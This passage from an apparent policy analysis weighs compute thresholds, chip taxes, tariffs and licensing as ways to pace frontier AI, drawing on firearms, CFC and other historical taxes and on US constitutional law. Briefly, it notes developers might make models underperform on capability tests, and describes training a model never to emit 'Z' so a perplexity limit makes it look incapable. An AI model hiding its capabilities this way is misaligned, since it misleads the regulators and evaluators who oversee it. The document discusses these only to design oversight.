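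Congress could also make the tax rate rise each year, as it did with the tax on ozone-depleting chemicals. A single increase would set developers back once but wouldn't slow the pace of progress afterward. To fully offset 8.4-fold annual growth in effective compute per dollar, one plus the tax rate would have to be multiplied by 8.4 every year, so a 20 percent tax would become a 908 percent tax after one year. No legislature is likely to vote for that. Even halving the growth, to 4.2-fold a year, would require raising the rate from 20 percent to 140 percent after one year, 380 percent after two and 860 percent after three.

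A fixed charge per point of chip performance partly adjusts for falling computing prices without scheduled updates, but it doesn't adjust for better algorithms. The earlier example of $0.38 per point of TPP adds up to 20 percent of the price of a $30,000 H100. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, the same charge equals 55 percent of the price per point after three years. The total cost of each point, including the tax, still falls from $2.28 to $1.07, but under a 20 percent tax it would fall to $0.83.

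### Testing what models can do

A law could regulate a model's abilities directly, without estimating algorithmic progress. A model that shows dangerous skills in a test would face the same rules whether its developer used 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP. But as Heim and Koessler argued, such a test comes too late to decide who needs a license to start training. A developer that wants to avoid the rules would also have a reason to make its model perform badly on the test.

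Tests may be more useful for deciding when to revise a threshold. An agency could track a combined index of test results, like the one in the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, and lower the threshold whenever AI ability rose faster than expected. In the paper's simulations, the method usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. However, it also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that contained none. An automatic rule would therefore lower the threshold because of false alarms fairly often, so a detected acceleration should prompt an expert review instead.

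An agency could monitor the research process too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures on how much AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. If AI systems began doing more of the research, regulators might be able to tell that algorithms were about to improve faster, before any new model showed it.

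### Limits based on pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposes an approach between counting FLOP and testing finished models. Developers would compare their models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of text it hasn't seen. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. Developers would agree on a limit, defined by loss and other measures, and promise not to pass it until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. They would then set the next limit.

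Nobody would have to lower a limit on loss as pretraining methods improved, because the loss already reflects those improvements. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member of the evaluation group METR who prefers loss to compute for this reason. Loss is also more practical than capability tests because developers can forecast it from smaller runs and measure it during training, so they can stop when they reach the limit.

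Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI would take eleven months to cross that range at the old rate but less than seven weeks at the new one, which leaves little time to negotiate the next limit.

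Loss per token is harder to compare between companies than to track within one. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 125 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.625. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside organization could fairly easily assemble a common set of test data.

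They worry more about cheating. A company could train a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. Any text containing a Z would then give it infinite perplexity, so the model would look incapable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they would have to read training code and data to find subtler ones.

Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He thinks loss is excellent for research, but that a limit based on it has drawbacks, which a complete system would need other measures to correct. One drawback, described earlier, is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think developers could plausibly now build a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone, without a better pretrained model. They also warn that the limit would create an overhang of unused pretraining methods, which thieves could steal in the meantime. They still favor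 the proposal as a first step, with an outside body to judge compliance, and would add limits on research into pretraining methods.

### Who can change the number, and how fast

A good method of revision is little use if nobody has the power to apply it in time.

| Number | Who can change it | Usual speed |
|---|---|---|
| Excise rate in a US statute | Congress | Months or years |
| Excise rate that follows a formula in the statute | Tax agency applies the formula | Every year or quarter, without a vote |
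| Existing tariff under Section 232 | President | Days or weeks |
| Threshold in a state statute | State legislature | One legislative session or more |
| Threshold that Congress leaves to an agency | The agency, by issuing a rule | Often a year or more, or less for an interim rule |
| EU threshold | European Commission | Three to six months after the Commission adopts the change |
| Voluntary limit on loss | The companies | As soon as they agree |

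Congress is slow to raise taxes. It left the federal gasoline tax at 18.4 cents a gallon for more than thirty years after 1993, while consumer prices roughly doubled. A formula would avoid repeated votes, and the IRS already adjusts many tax amounts for inflation each year. But algorithmic progress has no official index like the one for inflation, and estimates of it range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. Congress would have to name a source or a method in the law, and companies would have billions of dollars at stake in any dispute over that choice. Chip price-performance would be easier to index because the agency would already know the price and speed of every taxed chip.

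The president can change a tariff by proclamation, so the January 2026 tariff is the fastest of these instruments to adjust. The next president can reverse the change just as quickly. The tariff also doesn't apply to chips made in the United States.

Thresholds vary more in how they can be updated. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 figure, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, which they can extend to six. President Biden's revoked order let the Commerce Secretary update its technical conditions. California's SB 53 only requires the state's technology department to recommend new definitions each year from 2027, so the legislature would still have to vote to lower the threshold.

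At these rates of progress, a threshold can be far out of date by the time it takes effect. Suppose an agency proposes the right threshold and takes 18 months to make it final. By then the threshold is about five times too high if algorithms improve threefold a year, and about 15 times too high if they improve sixfold. After three months, the length of the EU's objection period, it would be only 30 to 60 percent too high.

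Congress could reduce the damage by putting a default into the law. The threshold might fall by a factor of three every January unless the agency published reasons for a different cut, within a range set by Congress. The threshold would then get a rough correction even if the agency was short of staff or caught in a lawsuit. The range would also help if a court asked how much discretion Congress had given the agency. Congress could do the same for a tax by setting a rate that rose each year unless the Treasury found that chip prices had stopped falling.

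## Learning from earlier taxes that worked as licenses

Congress has several times taxed things it wanted people to stop making or using, often because it doubted it could ban them. Two of these taxes are especially useful for judging a chip tax. The National Firearms Act of 1934 combined a heavy tax with registration and government approval. The excise on ozone-depleting chemicals, which began in 1990, ran alongside a legally required phaseout of those chemicals.

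### The National Firearms Act

Congress passed the Act in response to gang violence during Prohibition. It covers machine guns, short-barreled rifles and shotguns, silencers, destructive devices such as missiles, and a few concealable weapons such as pen guns, but not ordinary handguns and rifles. For most of the Act's history, anyone who made or transferred a covered weapon owed $200. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF* (2026), puts that at roughly $5,000 in today's money. A Thompson submachine gun cost about $200 in 1934, so the tax doubled its price. For a sawed-off shotgun, the tax was many times the gun's value.

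The tax was only one part of the procedure, which still applies to machine guns and destructive devices:

1. The owner applies to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) for permission to transfer the weapon, and pays the tax. The application gives the manufacturer, serial number, caliber and barrel length.
2. The buyer supplies fingerprints, a photograph and personal details, and sends a copy of the application to the chief local law enforcement officer, who can tell ATF about anything that might disqualify the buyer.
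3. ATF approves or refuses the transfer, which can take weeks. The buyer can't take the weapon home until then.
4. ATF enters the buyer's name and address in a central registry, and the buyer must keep proof of registration.

Someone who wants to make a weapon has to file a similar application and get approval before starting. Violations carry up to ten years in prison. In practice, the Act created a license, and the tax was both its price and the legal reason for requiring it.

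The Supreme Court accepted that reason in *Sonzinsky v. United States* (1937). Sonzinsky was a gun dealer who hadn't paid the annual tax on dealers, which was also $200. He argued that the tax was a penalty meant to suppress the trade, which only the states could do. The Court answered that every tax discourages what it falls on to some extent, and that judges shouldn't look for Congress's hidden motives. The dealers' tax raised some money, though only 27 dealers paid it in 1934 and 22 in 1935. The Court upheld the registration rules because they helped the government collect the tax.

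Registration also raised a self-incrimination problem. The original Act told people to register weapons that they had often obtained illegally, so filling in the form amounted to a confession. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Court held that the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination was a full defense to a charge of failing to register. Congress rewrote the rules the same year. The duty to register now falls on the maker, manufacturer or importer, as an ATF rule in the Federal Register (2026) explains, and the government can't use registration information to prosecute someone for an earlier or simultaneous offense. The Court upheld the new version in *United States v. Freed* (1971). A registry of accelerators would have less trouble with self-incrimination, since companies buy nearly all of them and a corporation can't claim the protection.

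It is hard to say how much violence the Act prevented. The gangs had already lost their main business when Prohibition ended in December 1933, six months before Congress passed the Act. Registered machine guns have rarely been used in crimes since, but few people owned machine guns even before the Act.

### How $200 stopped being prohibitive

Congress never raised the tax. By 2025 inflation had removed about 96 percent of its value, and $200 added only 25 percent to the price of an $800 silencer. A tax that had kept up with prices would have added $5,000. According to ATF, 2,195,034 weapons covered by the Act changed hands in 2025, although the transfer tax didn't apply to transfers between businesses that paid the annual tax.

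By then, the paperwork probably deterred more buyers than the tax did. One person who later challenged the Act said the registration requirements had kept him from buying, and manufacturers said they were losing customers for the same reason.

In 1986 Congress barred civilians from acquiring machine guns made after that May, but let them keep trading the ones already registered. Because the supply is fixed, a transferable machine gun now commonly sells for tens of thousands of dollars, and the $200 tax hardly matters. The limit was practical to enforce because the registry already listed every gun that qualified. A government that began with a chip tax and a registry could likewise move to a cap later without first finding the chips.

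Inflation took 91 years to erode the gun tax. Better algorithms would erode a fixed charge per point of chip performance far sooner. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the charge per unit of effective compute falls by 96 percent in less than two years. Even if they improve only threefold a year, the same fall takes just under three years.

### Registration after the tax fell to zero

In 2025, gun-rights supporters in Congress tried to use a budget bill to remove silencers and some other weapons from the Act. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the special rules for such bills didn't allow this, so the supporters cut the tax instead. On January 1, 2026, the tax on making or transferring silencers, short-barreled rifles and shotguns, and the miscellaneous concealable weapons fell to $0, but the registration requirements stayed in the law.

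Gun owners, manufacturers and associations sued on July 4, 2025, the day President Trump signed the bill, and 15 states joined them. The *Amended Complaint* from the South Carolina Attorney General's Office argues that the Supreme Court had upheld the Act as a tax and the registration rules as a way to collect it, and that for most of the weapons there was no longer any tax to collect.

Judge James Hendrix of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas agreed on August 5, 2026. He wrote that a tax has to produce at least some revenue, and that these provisions no longer helped produce any. The government had offered other grounds for keeping them.

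It argued first that registration helped ATF collect an annual tax of $500 or $1,000 that gun businesses still owe, since someone who keeps transferring silencers may be an unlicensed dealer. Hendrix replied that the business tax has its own registration rules, and he found its link to individual transfers very weak. In 2025, ATF had refused 691 applications because of problems with the business tax, equal to 0.03 percent of that year's transfers. He also rejected the argument that the Constitution's Necessary and Proper Clause, which lets Congress pass laws to carry out its other powers, could justify the registration rules instead. The plaintiffs had pointed out that, on that theory, Congress could charge grocers $1 a year and then demand fingerprints from anyone who wanted to own broccoli.

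The government's remaining argument was that Congress can regulate guns under its power over interstate commerce. Hendrix accepted that Congress doesn't have to name the power it is using. But he thought a court must be able to find that power in the law, and these provisions mention only taxes, while the Gun Control Act of 1968 refers repeatedly to interstate commerce. Another judge would probably be most likely to question this part of the ruling, because it strikes down rules that Congress might have been able to enact with different wording.

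Higher courts won't settle the matter in this case. The judge gave the government a week to ask for a delay, and the Justice Department didn't ask for one, according to Lickenbrock (2026), in *Trump DOJ Allows Lapse in NFA Enforcement*, written for the gun-control group Everytown. Members of Congress who had supported the 2025 change urged the department not to appeal. In a letter published by Senator Daines's office (2026), they agreed that a tax set to zero can't support the system built to collect it. The solicitor general confirmed in a letter filed on October 1 that there would be no appeal, as Krebs (2026) reports in *Not Seeking 'Revenge,’ DOJ Lets Current Over the Counter Suppressor Sales Go Unchallenged*. The president had ordered the department not to appeal, according to unnamed sources in CBS News' *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits*.

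The ruling protects only the plaintiffs, their members and their customers, according to OPB's *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision* (2026). But on October 9, ATF stopped requiring registration of the untaxed weapons nationwide, except for buyers in about 15 states whose own laws rely on the federal process, according to ABC News' *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns* (2026). ATF wrote in an open letter that it will run the Act "on a voluntary basis" for these weapons (quoted in Lickenbrock, 2026, *ATF Stops Enforcing National Firearms Act*). Licensed dealers still have to run background checks, but private sellers in some states don't, as Lickenbrock (2026) points out in *ATF Calls Failure to Enforce NFA "Liberty and Justice For All"*.

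Other lawsuits make the same claim. The Missouri Attorney General's Office has asked a federal court there to block the requirements for untaxed weapons. In September senators asked the Justice Department whether it would keep defending the Act in two further cases, *Brown v. ATF* in Missouri and *Roberts v. ATF* in Kentucky (Senator Padilla's office, *Letter to AG Blanche Regarding Defense of National Firearms Act* (2026)). The registration provisions are still in the statute, so unless another court strikes them down, a later administration could resume enforcing them against anyone the injunction doesn't cover.

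A chip registry that rested only on a tax would have the same weakness. Even without the votes to repeal the registry, its opponents could set the tax rate to zero in a budget bill and then sue.

### The tax on ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard coolant in refrigerators and car air conditioners, and manufacturers also used them to make foam and clean electronics. They destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to limit CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals in fire extinguishers. Congress added an excise on January 1, 1990:

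Tax per pound = base rate × ozone-depletion factor

The factor is the damage a pound of the chemical does relative to a pound of CFC-11. The base rate was $1.37 in 1990 and 1991. It rose to $5.35 in 1995 and has gone up 45 cents a year since without another vote, reaching $19.30 in 2026.

| Chemical | Typical use | Factor | Tax per pound, 1990 | 1995 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | Refrigerators, car air conditioners | 1.0 | $1.37 | $5.35 | $19.30 |
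| CFC-113 | Cleaning electronics | 0.8 | $1.10 | $4.28 | $15.44 |
| Methyl chloroform | Industrial solvent | 0.1 | Not yet taxed | $0.54 | $1.93 |
| Halon-1301 | Fire extinguishers | 10.0 | Temporarily exempt | $53.50 | $193.00 |

CFC-12 had sold for about $1 a pound or less, so the tax more than doubled its price at once. A charge per point of TPP has the same structure, with the chip's speed in place of the ozone-depletion factor, but speed doesn't measure harm directly as that factor does.

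Congress exempted chemicals that a factory used up completely to make other products, since they would never reach the atmosphere. Unlike a rebate for inference, the exemption was fairly easy to check, because the chemical no longer existed afterward.

### Stocks and imported products

To discourage stockpiling, Congress charged a floor-stocks tax on chemicals that companies were holding for sale or further manufacturing on January 1, 1990. It did the same at each later increase, charging only the difference between the old and new rates. A wholesaler with 10,000 pounds of CFC-12 on January 1, 1995, owed another $10,000 because the base rate had risen by $1 per pound.

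For a chip tax with a rising rate, this would mean counting unsold accelerators every January. Distributors already keep such inventories, but buyers could still avoid each increase by installing their chips before it takes effect.

The tax also covered imported products. Otherwise, a manufacturer could have avoided it by moving its factory abroad and shipping goods made with untaxed CFCs to the United States. An importer owed tax on the chemicals inside a product and on those used to make it, such as the CFC-113 that cleaned a circuit board and then evaporated. In 1993, the tax on an imported car with two pounds of CFC-12 in its air conditioner was $6.70.

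Importers often did not know how much CFC a foreign supplier had used. They could report the exact weight if they knew it, or use the standard weight that the Internal Revenue Service published for that type of product. If neither was available, they could pay 1 percent of the product's value.

The same approach could, in principle, reach accelerators in foreign data centers if Congress taxed AI services sold in the United States according to the untaxed chips behind them. Standard weights worked for refrigerators because refrigerators are much alike, but AI models vary more. If a foreign cluster of 20,000 accelerators had avoided $120 million in tax and trained one model for American customers and another for Europeans, the IRS would have to find out which cluster trained which model and then apply some rule for dividing the tax.

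### What the tax did and what the phaseout did

The tax operated alongside a cap. From 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency limited production and imports by issuing tradable allowances to companies in proportion to what they had produced or imported in 1986. The agency reduced the allowances over time, and production of new CFCs for most uses ended at the start of 1996. One reason for the tax was that the cap would raise prices by making the chemicals scarce, giving a windfall to companies that had received free allowances.

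CFC use fell quickly, but the tax and the cap were both in force, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributed. The best evidence that the tax mattered is that US production was well below the legal limit in the early 1990s. If the cap had been the only constraint on production, companies should have used nearly all their allowances. The economist Robert Stavins has suggested that the tax may have become the effective limit.

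But other things were also reducing demand for CFCs in those years. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and in June 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000. A supermarket choosing a refrigeration system that would last fifteen years had good reason to avoid CFCs at any tax rate. Electronics companies found they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning, sometimes at lower cost. The European Union phased out CFCs a year before the United States without a similar EU-wide tax.

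The tax probably sped up the early reductions, when allowances were plentiful, but production stopped because of the legal deadline. The ozone case is therefore weaker evidence for a chip tax without a cap than it first appears, because CFC buyers knew that waiting for the tax to end wouldn't help them.

High prices also created a black market. Owners of older cars needed CFC-12 to refill their air conditioners, and in the mid-1990s it was still cheap to make in countries that had more time under the Protocol to phase it out. Smugglers labeled new CFCs as recycled, declared them as cargo bound for another country, or hid them among cylinders of legal gas. Customs officials in Miami described CFCs as the port's most valuable contraband after illegal drugs. Estimates of smuggling nationwide ran to 10,000 tons a year or more, on which the 1995 tax would have been over $100 million. The IRS,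 the customs service and the Environmental Protection Agency began joint investigations, and prosecutors won a series of convictions.

CFC-12 was easier to smuggle than accelerators would be. Cylinders of gas look alike, and the buyers were thousands of small garages that didn't ask where the gas came from, whereas the buyers of accelerators would be a handful of frontier developers.

### Bank notes, matches and drugs

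Before the Civil War, state-chartered banks printed their own paper money. In 1865 Congress voted to tax these notes at 10 percent whenever a bank paid them out, to make room for notes from the new national banks. A bank that lent its notes at 7 percent interest now lost money on them. State bank notes in circulation fell from about $143 million in 1865 to $20 million in 1866 and $4 million in 1867. The Supreme Court upheld the tax in *Veazie Bank v. Fenno* (1869). But the state banks survived by turning to checking accounts, which the tax didn't cover, and by the 1890s they outnumbered national banks.

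The tax on white phosphorus matches succeeded more completely. White phosphorus caused a disfiguring jaw disease among workers in match factories. The Diamond Match Company owned the patent on a safe alternative, and Congress hesitated to force other manufacturers to buy from it. Diamond gave up the patent in 1911. In 1912 Congress imposed a tax of two cents per hundred matches, which was more than the matches sold for, and banned imports and exports. It also required manufacturers to register and put a stamp on every package. The few manufacturers could all switch at modest cost, so production ended and the tax raised almost nothing.

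Congress used small taxes to impose extensive controls on drugs. The Harrison Narcotics Tax Act of 1914 charged doctors, pharmacists and other suppliers of opiates and cocaine $1 a year and required them to register and record their transactions on government forms. The Supreme Court upheld the Act by one vote in *United States v. Doremus* (1919). Officials then used it to prosecute doctors who prescribed opiates to keep addicted patients comfortable, although nothing in its text concerned addiction. What looked like a record-keeping law became a prohibition, mostly through enforcement, and many of the patients went to illegal dealers.

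Congress passed the Marihuana Tax Act of 1937 a few months after *Sonzinsky* and modeled it closely on the firearms law. The tax was $1 an ounce on transfers to registered people and $100 an ounce on transfers to anyone else. Hardly anyone paid, and the Act worked mainly by threatening prison for people who had the drug without proof of payment. In *Leary v. United States* (1969), the Court found the same flaw as in *Haynes*, because people who applied to pay the tax would have exposed themselves to prosecution under state law. The following year, Congress replaced the Act with a direct ban based on its power over interstate commerce.

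### Would accelerators meet the same conditions?

The taxes that worked had several features in common, and accelerators share some of them.

| Taxed item | Easy to count? | Few producers? | Substitute for users | Who registered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State bank notes | Yes | No | National bank notes, then checks | Banks already filed returns | Notes nearly gone in two years |
| White phosphorus matches | Yes | Yes | Safer matches | Manufacturers | Production ended |
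| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Yes, by weight | Yes | Available for most uses by 1996 | Producers, importers and some buyers | Production ended, with a cap |
| National Firearms Act weapons | Yes | At first | Ordinary guns | Every weapon and its owner | Restrictive until inflation eroded the tax |
| Opiates and cocaine | Only in legal trade | No | None for addicted patients | Doctors and sellers | Legal supply controlled, illegal supply grew |
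| Marijuana | Hardly | No | Illegal supply | Almost nobody | Prohibition through prosecution |
| Accelerators | Yes | Yes | Few, and mostly slower | Nobody yet | |

Accelerators are easy to count, but Congress would find it harder to target frontier AI by taxing them, because most accelerators never help train a frontier model. The tax on white phosphorus matches did not have this problem, because every match endangered the workers who made it.

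Advanced accelerators also come from a small number of companies, and this matters as much as it did for matches and CFCs. Someone with a workshop can make a silencer, and marijuana grows in a garden, but an advanced accelerator needs a factory like TSMC's. The tax on bank notes shows that a tax can succeed with many producers if they already report to the government. Existing reporting matters less for a tax on the few designers and importers of accelerators than for one that depends on rental records from hundreds of small cloud companies.

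The biggest difference is that accelerators have no comparable substitute. Ordinary processors are far too slow for frontier training, and other companies' accelerators would be taxed too. Match companies and refrigerator makers could give customers the same service without the taxed material, so the earlier taxes did little lasting damage and opposition faded. Without such a substitute, a chip tax would do more lasting damage to other industries.

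The substitutes that do exist would mostly undermine the tax. A developer could rent accelerators abroad or put more effort into efficient training methods. A refrigerator company that found a way to use less CFC advanced the purpose of the law, but an AI developer that finds a way to train the same model with fewer chips pays less tax and still builds the model. Similarly, the tax on state bank notes eliminated the notes, but the banks replaced them with checking accounts and went on lending.

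No registry of accelerators exists yet, but one would be practical. ATF reported almost 2.2 million weapons transferred in 2025, so a federal agency can run a registry on that scale. A cloud company could register thousands of chips in one application. The registry would also stay useful even if inflation eroded the tax, as happened with guns. It would be most useful if it recorded who controlled each chip as well as who bought it.

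The rates in the successful cases were also far higher than those usually proposed for chips. The tax on matches and the first tax on CFC-12 each exceeded the product's price, and the tax on bank notes exceeded what a bank could earn by lending them. A $30,000 accelerator that rents for $2 an hour around the clock brings in about $70,000 over four years, so a 20 percent tax on its price would take less than 9 percent of that revenue. Matching the rate on matches or CFC-12 would require a tax of at least $30,000 per chip. Evading that tax would be worth at least five times as much as evading the 20 percent tax, so customs officers would have to expect much more smuggling.

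## Drafting for US courts and changes of government

A federal tax of $30,000 per accelerator would probably be as lawful as one of $6,000, because courts have seldom struck down a federal tax for being too high. They look more closely at what triggers the tax and who enforces it. Licensing relies on a different constitutional power, and many objections to it concern how much Congress leaves an agency to decide. Both measures also have to survive a change of government, and a statute does so much more easily than a presidential order.

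### The limits on a federal tax

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, lists three restrictions on Congress's general power to tax. Congress must divide a direct tax among the states by population, make other taxes uniform throughout the country, and leave exports untaxed.

A tax on making, selling or importing chips is an indirect tax, so it has to be uniform. According to *The Federal Taxing Power*, by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, such a tax must work the same way everywhere in the United States. Congress couldn't charge 20 percent in Virginia and 10 percent in Ohio to win over Ohio's senators. It can make some exceptions, though. In *United States v. Ptasynski* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed an exemption for certain Alaskan oil because Congress had neutral reasons for it, such as the cost of drilling there.

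An annual charge on chips that companies already own would be riskier. The Court has never fully explained what makes a tax direct, but it has treated taxes on owning personal property as direct, and direct taxes must be divided among the states by population. Suppose the charge is meant to raise $20 billion, and two states each have 2.5 percent of the population. Owners in each state would owe $500 million in total. If one state had 20 percent of the country's accelerators and the other had 0.1 percent, owners in the second would pay 200 times as much per chip. Congress could reduce this risk by taxing an activity, such as each hour of rented computing, instead of ownership. A one-time tax on unsold stock is also fairly safe, since the Court upheld one on tobacco in *Patton v. Brady* (1902).

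Bills for raising revenue must start in the House of Representatives, but the Senate can amend them heavily. In 1909 it replaced an inheritance tax in a House bill with a corporate tax, and the Supreme Court accepted the result. A federal appeals court held in 2014 that a tax meant mainly to change behavior isn't a revenue bill. A sponsor can avoid that question by introducing the chip tax in the House.

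### Tax or penalty?

In 1918 the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on interstate sales of goods made with child labor. According to the American Bar Association, Congress responded with a 10 percent tax on the profits of businesses that employed children. In *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture* (1922), the Court held that this was a penalty rather than a tax, partly because a factory owed a tenth of its yearly profits whether it had employed one child for a day or hundreds all year. Justia's *Purposes of Taxation* points to two other features that troubled the Court: the employer owed the tax only if it knew the child was too young, and Labor Department officers could inspect the business.

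The leading modern case is *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), which concerned a requirement that most Americans buy health insurance or pay a sum with their tax return. Chief Justice John Roberts and four other justices thought Congress couldn't impose the requirement under its power over commerce. But Roberts and a different group of four upheld the payment as a tax, as Cushman explains in *NFIB v. Sebelius and the Transformation of the Taxing Power*. The payment's aim of changing behavior was not a significant factor, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the law could be read as leaving it legal to go without insurance.

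The table compares those two payments with a chip tax and with a charge that applies only to developers who train without a license.

| | Child labor tax | Health insurance payment | 20% chip tax | $1 billion charge on unlicensed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Tenth of profits, however small the violation | No more than the cost of insurance | Rises with the value of chips bought | Same for every run above the threshold |
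| Depends on what the payer knew? | Yes | No | No | Perhaps |
| Who enforces it | Tax and labor officials | IRS | Customs and IRS | AI agency |
| Is the taxed conduct otherwise lawful? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Classification | Penalty | Tax | Almost certainly a tax | Probably a penalty |

A penalty can still be constitutional. The distinction between a tax and a penalty decides a case only when Congress has no other power to regulate the conduct, and Congress almost certainly can regulate frontier training as commerce. The drafter should therefore cite both the commerce and taxing powers in the text, especially for a chip registry, because the Texas judge who struck down the untaxed firearms rules in August found no reference to commerce in them.

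### Exports and the Nvidia and AMD payments

The Export Clause bars Congress from taxing "Articles exported from any State." A tax on all chips doesn't violate the clause merely because some buyers later ship theirs abroad. But in 1923 the Supreme Court barred a sales tax on baseball equipment that the seller had handed to a carrier for export to Venezuela. A chip tax would therefore have to exempt accelerators that an Arizona factory sells directly to a data center in Finland. This means Congress can't tax exports of American-made chips to discourage companies from moving their computing abroad.

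Since 2025 the government has negotiated deals for a share of chip export revenue, which may conflict with this clause. In April 2025 it blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and a comparable AMD chip. Nvidia's chief executive agreed with President Trump on August 6 to pay the government 15 percent of the revenue from these sales, and the Commerce Department approved export licenses two days later, according to the Tax Policy Center. AMD accepted the same terms. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. In December 2025 he announced a similar arrangement for Nvidia's faster H200, at 25 percent.

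The government can charge exporters a user fee to pay for a service it provides. If reviewing an application costs $50,000, a fee of about that size is probably lawful. A charge of 15 percent on $1 billion of sales is $150 million, and it would double if sales doubled, even though the review would cost the same. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) argues that the payments fail the user-fee test for this reason. The government's best answer for the H20 was that those chips traveled from Taiwan to China and never left "any State." The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether that matters.

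That answer doesn't work for the H200 arrangement, because these chips have to pass through the United States for testing. The government now collects its 25 percent through the import tariff of January 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) gives arguments for and against treating this charge as an import tariff rather than an export tax. In favor, the importer pays when the chips arrive, some chips for domestic use might also owe the duty, and chips made in the United States for China would not. Against, the duty may fall only on chips that are then exported, and those chips enter the country only because of the testing rule.

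The arrangement may also violate two statutes. The Export Control Reform Act forbids any fee "in connection with" an application for an export license. Section 232, the basis for the tariff, lets the president adjust imports, but the tariff may be intended to collect money from exports without reducing imports.

These questions may never get a clear answer in court. Chipmakers have little reason to sue, since they could lose their licenses if they won. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware in January 2026, but only for company records. Dong thinks many others could sue, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that lose Chinese customers, American buyers who face higher prices, and states that collect less corporate tax.

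Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, then stopped shipments, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A 25 percent duty on the chips sold would be $600 million if customs valued them at their sale price. China has restricted imports of the H200, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November.

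### Taxes by Congress and tariffs by the president

A president can impose tariffs in peacetime only if a statute grants that power. In 2025 Trump relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 for tariffs on most imports. The Act lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency that comes largely from abroad.

The Supreme Court ruled against the president by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* on February 20, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that the majority didn't think "regulate" ordinarily includes taxing, and the government couldn't name any statute in which it did. None of the Act's other verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit," lets the president raise revenue. The Act also covers exports, so the government's reading would have authorized export taxes, which the Constitution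 forbids.

A president who wanted to slow AI with a tariff would have to use another law, and each has limits. Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows a surcharge of at most 15 percent for 150 days, and only for certain international payments problems. If such a surcharge raised the cost of compute by the full 15 percent, developers would make up the loss in about 24 days, given the estimate of sixfold annual algorithmic progress and a 1.4-fold annual gain in chip price-performance.

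Section 232 has no maximum rate or fixed end date, and the Court distinguished it from IEEPA because Section 232 refers to duties. But the president first needs a Commerce Department finding that the imports threaten national security. The finding behind the January tariff was about dependence on foreign suppliers, so a tariff meant to slow AI would probably need a new one. A challenger could then point out that accelerators made in Arizona can be used to train the same models as those made in Taiwan.

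Neither law would let the president carry out his November threat to tax American companies for building data centers abroad. A data center in Finland isn't an import, so he would need Congress to authorize the tax.

A tariff with a doubtful legal basis may also change behavior less than a legally secure one at the same rate. Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned in dissent that the government might have to refund billions of dollars in IEEPA tariffs. If a cloud company expects to get back $8 million in duty on a shipment of servers, the tariff's main cost to the company is the interest on that money until the refund arrives.

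### When companies can sue

The federal Anti-Injunction Act generally bars lawsuits to block a tax before it is collected, so a taxpayer has to pay first and then claim a refund. If the tax is an excise on separate sales, a company can usually pay it on one sale and sue over that payment. A cloud company with a $120 million bill could therefore challenge the tax after paying $6,000 on a single sale, but the IRS could demand the rest while the case continued.

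This protection depends on how Congress words the law. The health insurance case went ahead before anyone had paid because Congress had called the payment a "penalty." Reporting rules get less protection. In *CIC Services v. IRS* (2021), the Court let a company challenge a reporting requirement immediately, even though the penalty for ignoring it was technically a tax. If a chip tax required cloud companies to submit rental records, they could probably challenge that requirement immediately too.

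Developers could challenge a licensing rule as soon as it threatened their plans and ask a judge to suspend it during the case. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited injunctions that protect people who aren't parties to a lawsuit, so one developer's injunction might not help its competitors. But courts may still be able to set aside an agency's whole rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions. A chip tax would probably stay in force during litigation, while a licensing rule might not.

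### The legal basis for a license

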